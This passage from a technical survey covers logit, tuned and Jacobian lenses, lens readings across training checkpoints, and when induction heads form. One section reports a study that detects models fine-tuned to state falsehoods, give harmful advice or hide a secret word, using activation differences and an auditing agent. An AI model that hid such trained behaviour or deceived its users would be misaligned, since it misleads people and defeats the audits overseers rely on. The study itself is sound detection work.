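A closer match helps in some applications and hurts in others. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect the altered prompts from how the answers' probabilities changed across layers. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks an altered prompt as more anomalous than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On the science questions of SciQ, the same detector did better with the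 logit lens, 0.70 to 0.64. A simpler method, which uses no lens and measures how unusual the middle layer's whole vector is, matched or beat the tuned lens on most tasks.

Steering a model means adding a vector to its residual stream to change the output, and the logit lens was clearly better than the tuned lens at choosing the layer for this. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to pick a layer of Gemma 2 2B for five families of concepts. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four families, while the tuned lens did so for only one. For sequences, the logit lens correctly picked layer 24, while the tuned lens picked layer 21, where steering had 47% of the best layer's effect. The paper's explanation is that steering acts through the model's actual output directions, which the logit lens measures and the tuned lens's correction partly removes.

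Using the tuned lens instead of the logit lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no significant change, though it used a single random seed.

### Does the model use what the lens finds?

A trained map can use information that the model doesn't use at that depth. Suppose a third number in the toy stream records that the text is about pets, and no later layer reads it. An attention head brings the word "cat" to the current position, but only in a later layer. In the training texts, a high third number correlates with a final prediction of "cat", so the tuned lens can show "cat" before that head runs.

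The training target partly answers this objection. Belrose and colleagues train the lens on the model's final distribution rather than the true next token, so information about the text that the final prediction doesn't reflect can't improve the lens's training score. But the pets number still helps predict the model's output, so the lens can still show an answer too early.

For a stronger answer, they developed causal basis extraction:

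1. Erase one direction from the vectors at layer l by replacing each vector's component along it with the average component, and measure how much the lens's output changes, as a KL divergence.
2. Search for the direction with the largest effect, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on.
3. Erase each of these directions from the model itself at layer l, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

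The pets number would have a large effect on the lens and none on the model. Belrose and colleagues found no such direction at layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

A direction could matter to both the lens and the model but change their predictions in different ways, so a second test compares the changes themselves. It replaces the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. It then compares the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities, using a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens less weight. For example, if the swap changes the lens's three log-probabilities by (−0.69, 0.69, 0) and the model's by (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the unweighted similarity is 0.97. In Pythia 160M, the similarity was higher in later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the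 tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These tests show that the lens relies on information the model eventually uses, but they don't show when the model uses it. Erasing a direction at layer 18 also removes it from the input of every later layer, so a direction that only the last layer uses would pass as easily as one that layer 19 uses. The search also takes a lot of compute because it finds one direction at a time.

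*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* has better evidence on timing. With the tuned lens, it found that models answering multiple-choice questions first bring the valid options (A, B, C and D) to the top ranks, then choose among them in later layers. It checked this without the lens by taking a vector from a prompt about a sentence's sentiment and inserting it at the same layer while Pythia 6.9B answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector was inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted past a certain depth. That depth closely matched the one where the lens showed the options reaching the top ranks, which supports the lens's timing for at least this coarse kind of change.

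There is also evidence that the tuned lens doesn't simply reproduce the model's final answer. When prompts contained examples with wrong answers, the final-output accuracy of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models fell to chance, but the tuned lens decoded more accurate answers from an earlier layer.

Tuned-lens readings can still contain information besides the model's progress toward an answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. They trained probes on only the tuned-lens values for "yes" and "no" at each layer. The probes recovered much about the image that the question hadn't mentioned, such as an object's material. Probes given the same number of the model's final logits recovered about as much of this information about the object in question, so the tuned lens's trained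 map can't be the only source. They recovered less about background objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it.

### Rare and common tokens

At the earliest layers, the logit lens's top guesses are mostly uncommon tokens, while the tuned lens's are mostly very common ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses.

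The paper interprets this as the model guessing from word frequency until it has more context, and reports ablations of the lens in support. But the tuned lens's training loss also favours this pattern. If a vector contains little information about the final output, the lens minimises its loss by predicting something close to the model's average prediction over all text, which ranks commas and "the" highest. It would do this even for a layer where the model has made no guess.

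This complicates any claim that models settle on rare tokens later than on common ones, because a lens that starts from common tokens could create the delay by itself. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, checked the claim with both lenses on five Pythia models. In their task, the model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to repeat the sixth. All the words in a sequence come from the same frequency band. They measured the depth at which each lens's decoded distribution converged to the model's final one. The table shows how much later this happened for the rarest band in the main comparison than for the most common, as a fraction of the model's depth.

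| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.151 | 0.152 | 1.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.111 | 0.138 | 1.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.76 |

Rarer words converged later in every model under both lenses. Since the lenses are biased in opposite directions in early layers, their agreement is good evidence that the delay comes from the model rather than the lens. The size of the delay is less certain, since in the 24-layer 1.4B model it is 6.6 layers by the logit lens and 5.0 by the tuned lens.

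Makou and colleagues trained their tuned lenses for 500 steps on random tokens, and warn that this mismatch with the task may affect calibration. The lenses also share the model's unembedding, so the comparison can't detect errors that the unembedding introduces. The cause of the delay is unknown. The lengths of the words' embedding vectors didn't predict it, and Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that rare and common words go through different circuits.

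### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduced a lens that replaces the trained map with a measurement of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual vector at layer l and position t, and the output is the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′:

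J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

They average over positions and 1,000 prompts, then decode as usual:

p_l = softmax( W_U · Norm(J_l h(l)) )

With J_l as the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The toy model shows how the three lenses differ on the rotated state (−0.4, 0.2), if the later layers always undo the rotation and add (1.8, 0.1):

| Lens | Vector it decodes | Cat, dog, fish |
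|---|---|---|
| Logit | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.22, 0.39, 0.39 |
| Jacobian | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.37, 0.46, 0.17 |
| Tuned | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

The Jacobian lens corrects the rotation but leaves out the constant, because a constant doesn't change with the input. The tuned lens includes the constant and produces the final answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a related criticism from Gurnee and colleagues, that the tuned lens learns correlations and tends to skip intermediate steps that a prompt leaves unstated. For example, when asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, a model may represent "France" before "euro", but training a map to match the output favors showing "euro".

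The difference between cause and correlation may be smaller than this suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout of the output. The connection relies on a Stein-type result, by which a function's average slope equals the slope of its best linear fit when the inputs are Gaussian. The paper also describes how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the Jacobian and the readout diverge. Information from other positions also makes them differ. In the pets example, a trained map uses the third number because it predicts what attention will fetch later, but the Jacobian gives that number no weight because changing it doesn't affect the output.

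The logit lens and tuned lens are still needed for tracking next-token predictions, because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions and so picks up words that the model might produce at some point. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The predicted next token became dominant only in the last few layers. A large divergence from the final output is therefore not evidence that this lens has failed.

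Its vectors are also useful for interventions, which is mostly not true of the logit and tuned lenses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Like the other two, it works mainly with single tokens. Fitting it requires an extra computation for each model, although *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fitted one lens per base model and reused it on fine-tuned versions with their own unembeddings. It also does poorly in the earliest layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

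## 2023–2026: applying the lens to successive checkpoints

The layers of a finished model share one unembedding, so a lens decodes all of them with the same matrix. Two checkpoints from the same run have different unembeddings, and training also changes the learned factors in the final normalisation and the sizes of the residual vectors. Suppose a middle layer gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 at step 10,000 and 0.3 at step 100,000. Any of these changes could explain the rise:

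- the layers up to that point compute something new, such as fetching a name from earlier in the text;
- they computed it already, but the unembedding now matches the directions they write in;
- the logits have the same proportions as before, but all of them are larger.

Only the first would mean that a circuit has formed, and the lens reading alone can't show which of the three happened.

### A change of scale

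In the toy model with "cat", "dog" and "fish", doubling every unembedding vector doubles every logit. The layers compute exactly what they did before, but most of the usual readings of the middle layer change:

| | Original | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fish) | 0.2, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.4, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Probabilities | 0.37, 0.46, 0.17 | 0.37, 0.55, 0.07 |
| Top token | dog | dog |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.89 |
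| Loss if "dog" is correct | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| D(final‖layer) | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The lower entropy and loss make the middle layer's predictions look more confident and more accurate. But the higher divergence suggests that they have moved further from the final output, because the final layer's logits have doubled too. The ranks and the settling layer stay the same, so rank-based readings are safer to compare between checkpoints, although a change of basis can still distort them.

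The logits grow when the unembedding vectors or the final normalisation's learned scale factors grow, or when the part of the residual vector that the unembedding uses becomes a larger share of the whole. Lengthening the residual vector doesn't increase the logits by itself, because the normalisation divides the length out.

A fitted temperature corrects for scale by dividing a layer's logits by a number T before the softmax, where T is the value that gives the lowest loss on separate text. Doubling the logits doubles the best T, so the corrected probabilities stay the same.

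*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) offers some evidence that this problem grows during training. It compares three models that run the same layers repeatedly and differ only in how many passes they made in pretraining. In one, the fitted temperature was close to 1 only at the depth used in training, and the share of the depth effect due to calibration rose steadily during training. In another, the temperature stayed near 1 at every depth and that share stayed near zero. An ordinary transformer resembles the first model because training applies its output stage only after the last layer, so the scale mismatch at its middle layers may also grow, but the experiment didn't test ordinary transformers.

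### Three ways to decode a series of checkpoints

The simplest design applies the logit lens to each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own normalisation and unembedding. All three kinds of change can affect the middle-layer readings.

A second design decodes every checkpoint with the same normalisation and unembedding, usually from the end of training. Any change in the reading must then come from the residual vectors, but these can change direction without changing what the model computes. Suppose an early checkpoint stores the toy state as (−0.4, 0.2), a quarter turn from its later form, and has an unembedding turned to match. Its own unembedding gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.46 and 0.17, the same as at the later checkpoint. The later unembedding gives 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 for the early state, so a change of basis alone looks like learning.

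Checkpoints from one run are unlikely to differ so drastically, but the last layer provides a check. If the fixed unembedding can't roughly reproduce an early checkpoint's own output from its last-layer vector, then the readings it gives for that checkpoint's middle layers mean little.

Decoding each checkpoint's vector with both unembeddings gives four readings, which help show where an improvement comes from. If the later vector decodes better with both matrices, the improvement is in the vector. If both vectors decode better with the later matrix, the improvement is in the unembedding. If only the matched pairs decode well, the checkpoints use different directions and the fixed design has failed.

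The third design trains a new tuned lens at each checkpoint with the same recipe. The trained maps can correct for a rotation and a constant offset, which removes much of the basis problem. However, each lens is trained to match its own checkpoint's output, which changes during training. An untrained model gives nearly the same, almost uniform prediction on every text, so a tuned lens can match it from any layer, and the KL divergence is already low at the first layer. As the output comes to depend more on the text, the divergence at that layer can rise even if the layer contains more information than before.

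| Design | Same at every checkpoint | Other causes of a changed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Own unembedding | the procedure | unembedding, normalisation, basis, scale |
| Fixed unembedding | the matrix and normalisation that decode the vector | drift in the directions the model uses |
| Refitted tuned lens | the training recipe | a changing target, differences in how well each lens trains |

Comparisons between finished models suggest some controls for the refitted lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained every lens from scratch on one corpus with identical settings, so that differences would reflect the models. Training and validation losses agreed closely at every layer, which makes overfitting unlikely but doesn't show that every lens came equally close to its best possible fit.

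*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary test, switching to another training corpus made a negligible difference to the divergences. The choice of text may therefore matter little, at least for finished models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) adds two checks on the code. A lens with an identity map should reproduce the logit lens, and a reading at full depth should reproduce the model's output.

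That paper also warns that both lenses measure how accessible a prediction is to a readout, not which layers compute it. This matters more when comparing checkpoints, because the same part of a model can change roles between them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows this for OLMo 1B with prompts that repeat a name. It replaced the residual vector at the name's second mention, in layers 4 to 7, with the vector from a matched prompt that didn't repeat the name. It then measured the logit difference in favor of the correct answer.

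| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Logit difference | Change after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 43.7% | −0.220 | +0.045 |
| Final | 100% | 4.425 | −5.137 |

At step 1,000, the information at the second mention slightly hurt the model, but by the end of training the model depended on it. Larger logits can't explain this change of sign. A lens might decode the repeated name from both checkpoints without showing the reversal, so a claim about what a layer does at two points in training needs an intervention at both.

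### Examples learned late settle in later layers

Belrose and colleagues avoided these problems by applying the lens only to the final checkpoint and taking the training history from the model's ordinary outputs. They used the version of Pythia 12B trained on deduplicated data and recorded the model's top answer to each multiple-choice question at 143 evenly spaced checkpoints.

The iteration learned is the earliest step from which the top answer stays the same. If the model answers A at step 1,000, B at step 2,000 and A from step 3,000 onward, the iteration learned is 3,000. The same rule applied to layers gives the prediction depth, which is the settling layer under another name. Belrose and colleagues computed both numbers for each question and report their rank correlation for eleven tasks, five of which are shown here:

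| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with the tuned lens, and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, one of those eight, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, so the choice of lens can reverse the conclusion.

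The definition of "learned" doesn't require the answer to be correct. LogiQA has four options per question, so an accuracy of 21.4% is no better than guessing, yet its correlation is about 0.5. This could be because when two answers have nearly equal probabilities, a small update from one more layer or another thousand training steps can swap their order. Such questions would settle late on both measures even if the model never learned to answer them.

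The correlations support the idea that some examples are difficult in both senses. They are weak evidence that circuits formed late in training are in the later layers, and they don't show how any middle layer changed during training.

### The language of the middle layers

At least two studies have applied a lens to a series of checkpoints, both to find out which language the intermediate predictions are in. Wendler and colleagues had reported in 2024 that when Llama 2 processes languages other than English, its middle layers often decode to English words before later layers decode to the target language.

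Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OpenSeal*, followed this pattern while continuing to train OLMo 2 7B on Chinese and nine Southeast Asian languages. They trained a "parallel" model on sentences paired with their English translations and a "multilingual" model on ordinary text in each language, using 34.7 billion tokens for each model. In both, a quarter of the data was English text like that used in the original pretraining. At successive checkpoints, they gave each model Chinese sentences to complete and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of Chinese and English words.

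Neither language had a meaningful probability below layer 20 of 32. Around layer 24, English dominated at every checkpoint in both models, and deeper layers moved toward Chinese. The models differed most around layer 30, where Chinese overtook English early and abruptly in the multilingual model but only late in training in the parallel one.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the parallel model "thinks" more in English and that this may reflect better transfer between languages. It also translated better from English, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 31.1, against 24.2 for the multilingual model.

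The lens results don't establish this explanation. Training on more Chinese text can raise the logits of Chinese words through the unembedding alone. Layer 24 stayed English throughout, which doesn't fit a uniform shift, but the effect of a changed unembedding could still vary between layers. The parallel model was also trained on much more English, since about a third of the tokens in the parallel corpus are English.

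Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model that could have served as a control. It kept the English sentences but replaced their translations with unrelated text, and its score from English fell to 22.0. But they present lens readings only for the other two models, so it's unclear whether adding English sentences or pairing them with translations caused the difference at layer 30.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, covered most of pretraining instead. They tested ten checkpoints each of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, matched by training tokens from 210 billion to about 4 trillion, on sentences in 21 languages. For each layer, they generated short continuations from its decoded predictions and used a separate classifier to identify each continuation's language. They also fitted a statistical model to the residual vectors of each language and used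 it to find which language a new vector most resembled, which gave them a comparison that doesn't involve the unembedding.

In OLMo 2, the vectors were already clearly separated by language at the first checkpoint, while the decoded language became more consistent over the first 20 to 30% of training. In Apertus, both measures changed sharply between about 20 and 40% of training. In both models, most of the change occurred in the last quarter of the layers. Throughout training, the two methods often gave different dominant languages for the same prompt.

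Some of the change in the decoded language could be a scale effect. Bayazit and colleagues sampled the continuations with a top-p rule, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, in this case 0.9. In the toy model, "dog" and "cat" have a total probability of 0.83, so "fish" can still be sampled. Doubling the logits raises that total to 0.93, which excludes "fish". If "fish" were the only word from another language, that language would disappear from the samples without any change in the layers.

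Bayazit and colleagues also ran the checkpoints through a version of the logit lens that always takes the top token, so scale doesn't affect the result. The result still depends on how well each layer's directions match the unembedding. They don't claim that either method is the correct one, because there is no ground truth for a model's internal language.

### What lens studies of pretraining have not measured

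Few studies have applied a lens throughout pretraining, so basic questions remain open. Neither of the two language studies reports decoding all checkpoints with one fixed unembedding or refitting a tuned lens at each checkpoint. Nobody appears to have published how the settling layer of the same tokens changes over a full training run, or how much scale, alignment with the unembedding and new computation each contribute to an improvement in a middle layer.

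These studies also omit the start of training. Bayazit and colleagues' first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues started from a model trained on 4 trillion, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion. The public Pythia checkpoints cover that early period, but no published lens study appears to show what the middle layers decode to as the heads form.

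Studies of factual recall have examined training time and layer depth separately. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured OLMo's answers at successive checkpoints. At step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability of recalling a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) applied the logit lens to finished models from several families and found that memorised answers and answers supplied in the prompt separate clearly only in the second half of the layers. Applying the logit lens to successive checkpoints would show whether frequent facts also become decodable at earlier layers as training continues.

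A lens may miss early stages of learning. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could retrieve facts stated in its prompt. After 17 billion tokens, the model chose the right answer from four options 24.9% of the time, which is about chance. But the order in which the prompt mentioned the facts already explained 29% of the variance in the model's internal vectors. A lens that tracks only the answer token could easily show nothing at that stage.

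### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so it is easier to keep using the same lens across checkpoints. For example, tuned lenses transferred from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, as described in the previous section. Belrose and colleagues concluded from this that fine-tuning hardly affected the representations the lens uses, and they proposed using the lens to monitor changes during fine-tuning.

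The largest increase in divergence, 0.3 bits per byte, comes to 1.2 bits per token if a token averages four bytes, which isn't negligible. A lens carried over from the base model can therefore reveal large changes, but a small change in its readings may only mean that the lens fits less well.

Subtracting the two models' vectors gives a more sensitive reading. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the residual vectors at the middle layer:

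δ(j) = average of [ h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j) ]

Averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text and leaves the constant shift from fine-tuning. In the toy model, the base state could be (0.2, 0.4) and the fine-tuned state (0.3, 0.4). Both decode to "dog", but their difference is (0.1, 0), which decodes to "cat". The final normalisation rescales the difference, so the decoded tokens show the kind of shift but not its size.

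Minder and colleagues decoded δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a token-repetition prompt. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's residual stream as it generated text. They applied this combination, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, to 33 models fine-tuned from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned the 33 models to state false claims as fact, give harmful advice, hide a secret word or, in one case, express a love of cats.

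The traces were often obvious. The cat-loving model was trained only on sequences of numbers, yet Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from its differences. Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models but received no hints about the training. Another language model graded the agent against agents without the lens results. The agent did more than twice as well at identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose, and over 30 times better on specific details. It had all three kinds of evidence, so these scores don't show how much the logit lens contributed.

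Ordinary fine-tuning would probably be harder to read. All the training examples for each of these models share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by adding much the same vector to its activations on every text, including texts on other subjects. Minder and colleagues suspect that this shift is a form of overfitting. In support of this, removing it made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

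Broader fine-tuning seems to leave weaker traces, at least in the one property that Bayazit and colleagues measured. They expected instruction tuning to move intermediate predictions toward English, but found little systematic change, and much less change than between pretraining checkpoints. If the difference between two models decodes to nothing recognisable, the fine-tuning may have lacked a single theme.

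## 2024–2026: what sets when the induction score rises

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and Barez and colleagues still describe them that way in 2026. A trainer who sees a flat induction score at step 1,000 also needs to know whether it should have risen by then. Experiments on small models with artificial tasks have since partly explained the abrupt rise, and a simple formula predicts roughly when it happens in language models.

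### What models learn before they match

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* used a task that a model can solve only by reading its context. The model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. It has to give that character's label. For example, if the sequence is A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help.

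With five possible labels, guessing gives 20% accuracy and a loss of ln 5 (about 1.61 nats). A two-layer attention-only model soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for a while, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats). It had learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the context, which requires no matching. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99% as the second-layer heads began to attend more to the correct label than to the incorrect one.

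*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) used sequences built from two to eight distinct symbols, in which each symbol set the probabilities of the next. These probabilities changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to infer them from the context. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, the models first predicted all symbols equally, then in proportion to how often each had appeared in the context, and finally according to which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the context.

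Take the context "a b b a b b b a", and suppose b comes next:

| Prediction based on | Probability of b | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Counts in the context | 5/8 | 0.47 |
| What followed earlier a's | 2/2 | 0 |

With only two earlier a's, an ideal predictor would assign b a probability somewhat below 1. Only the last row requires an induction head, one that attends to every token that followed an earlier a, but the middle row already improves the loss. In a language model, the loss on repeated random tokens can similarly fall before any head matches prefixes, so an early drop doesn't mean that the head scores are about to rise.

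### Parts that only help together

The usual explanation for the jump is that a previous-token head and an induction head are each of little use without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* adds that the model must also learn to copy the attended label to the output, which takes time. Earlier work had mostly studied the matching and assumed that copying was easy.

To study how the steps depend on each other, the researchers intervened during training as well as on saved checkpoints. Their method, clamping, holds chosen activations at set values while the rest of the model keeps learning. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly, and argue that their interaction may produce the jump.

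A toy calculation shows how smooth parts can give an abrupt whole. Let the benefit of a circuit be the product a·b·c of the strengths of its three parts. Gradient descent strengthens a at a rate of b·c, because that is how much a small increase in a adds to the product. The same goes for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, they grow like this:

| Time | Strength of each part | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
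| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Seven eighths of the benefit arrives in the last ninth of the time, though the data and the learning rate don't change. A monitor that measured only the benefit would show almost nothing for most of that time.

The circuit in the trained model was also highly redundant. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction-like attention. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. With the other seven removed, the strongest head still gave about 98% accuracy. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many.

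The extra heads did affect timing. When the researchers trained the model with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, but the jump came later than with all eight active. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model. The other heads ranked differently on these two measures, so a head's development seems to depend partly on the other heads.

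### Three numbers that describe the circuit

Muşat and colleagues simplified the problem enough to prove results about it. Their model receives N item-label pairs, then an item whose label it must give. It has two attention layers with one head each, and keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. For the proof, they assume that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the entire data distribution, and that no direction in the input vectors is special.

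Such a model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an input vector. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can only move the weights within a 19-dimensional subspace. They describe a position in it with 19 pseudo-parameters, each of which scales a fixed pattern in one of the weight matrices. In their experiments, only three were large at the end of training:

- α, how strongly each label attends to the item before it;
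- β, how strongly the final item attends to the label that has retrieved a matching item;
- γ, how strongly the output uses the label that the second layer retrieves.

Together these three parameters make an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in much the same way as when they trained all 19, and slightly sooner. Reddy had earlier described an induction head with three corresponding parameters. Muşat and colleagues explain how gradient descent arrives at them.

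They counted each number as learned once it exceeds 1/2 and proved, under some further assumptions, that γ is always learned first, then β, then α. Before training, attention returns an average of everything in the context. That average includes the correct label, so passing it to the output helps a little, in proportion to 1/N, which is enough for γ to grow. β can grow next because the untrained first layer already carries a faint trace of each item to its label. This signal is also proportional to 1/N, which makes β's gradient proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ have been learned, α has a strong gradient and catches up quickly.

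The time to learn γ therefore grows in proportion to N, and the time to complete the circuit in proportion to N². Doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

The order probably doesn't carry over to language models. In this task, attention to the preceding item comes last, but in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the previous-token scores rose before the induction scores. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps complete common phrases in ordinary text, so a previous-token head is useful before any induction head exists.

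### A formula for batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues studied what determines when the induction score rises in models trained on ordinary text. Most of their models were two-layer transformers with 50 million parameters and eight heads per layer. They trained each on a billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints, 20 of them before 100 million tokens. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They also trained models of 125 and 350 million parameters and included six public Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

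For each model, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to its curve: an initial flat part, a steep rise and a plateau. They define the emergence point as the first knot, where the flat part meets the rise. Over 35 models, they found

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before emergence, B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of tokens before emergence is U·B·C.

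With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is about 2.8 × 73.5, or 205. Since e^13.26 is about 574,000, emergence should come after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Pythia's settings are B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which give about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

With the larger batch and context, emergence takes one-seventh as many updates but eighteen times as many tokens. According to the formula, doubling the batch reduces the updates by 23% and increases the tokens by 55%. Doubling the context reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%. The order in which two runs with different settings reach emergence can therefore change when they are plotted against tokens instead of updates.

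### The start of the rise and the end of it

The first knot, which marks emergence, comes well before the score is high. Suppose a score stays at 0.02 until step 400, rises linearly to 0.80 at step 1,200, then levels off. Emergence is at step 400, but the score doesn't reach 0.5 until about step 890. If it rose half as fast, emergence would still be at step 400, but the score would reach 0.5 at about step 1,380. A monitor that records only when the score crosses a threshold therefore can't distinguish a later start from a slower rise.

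This difference probably also explains why 0.8 billion tokens is so much earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion window Olsson and colleagues gave for their models. Their models also differed from Pythia in batch size and context length.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest Pythia models with frequent checkpoints and recorded when the main induction head formed. They ended each window roughly when the head's score reached 0.4 to 0.5, which was near step 2,000 for the 14-million-parameter model, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. All four are at least twice the 390 updates that the formula gives for the start.

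These end points also come earlier in larger models, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when the rise starts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the two smallest models are below the formula's range, and a larger model's score could start rising at the same step but climb faster. The 14-million-parameter model also has only four heads per layer, while the largest of the four models has twelve. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, having fewer heads delayed the jump.

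### How far to trust the formula

The reported correlation between predicted and observed emergence in tokens is 0.986. This overstates the fit, because both token counts contain the factor B·C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Even a constant guess for U would give a fairly high correlation. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the updates for the other seven. Over five splits of this kind, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

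They trained six of the configurations with three random seeds each. They report the averages as logarithms, apparently in base 10, so the observed values below are geometric means:

| Batch, context | Updates by the formula | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16, 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16, 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16, 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128, 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
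| 512, 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula's largest error is a factor of about 1.6, so it can distinguish a rise at 400 updates from one at 4,000, but not from one at 600. Random seeds can't account for much of this error, because one standard deviation between seeds was at most about 16%. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to these runs, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47 on average, while the one for context length stayed near 0.6.

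The evidence also does not rule out an effect of model size. The 95% confidence interval allows a hundredfold increase in parameters to multiply or divide the number of updates by up to about 1.8. The six Pythia models, which include all the largest models, have public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 but none in between. A predicted emergence at step 390 falls between those checkpoints, so differences of about a hundred steps between these models would be hard to detect.

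The formula doesn't include the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, for every model they trained themselves, so their results can't show how a different rate would change the timing.

### Why a longer context can help or hurt

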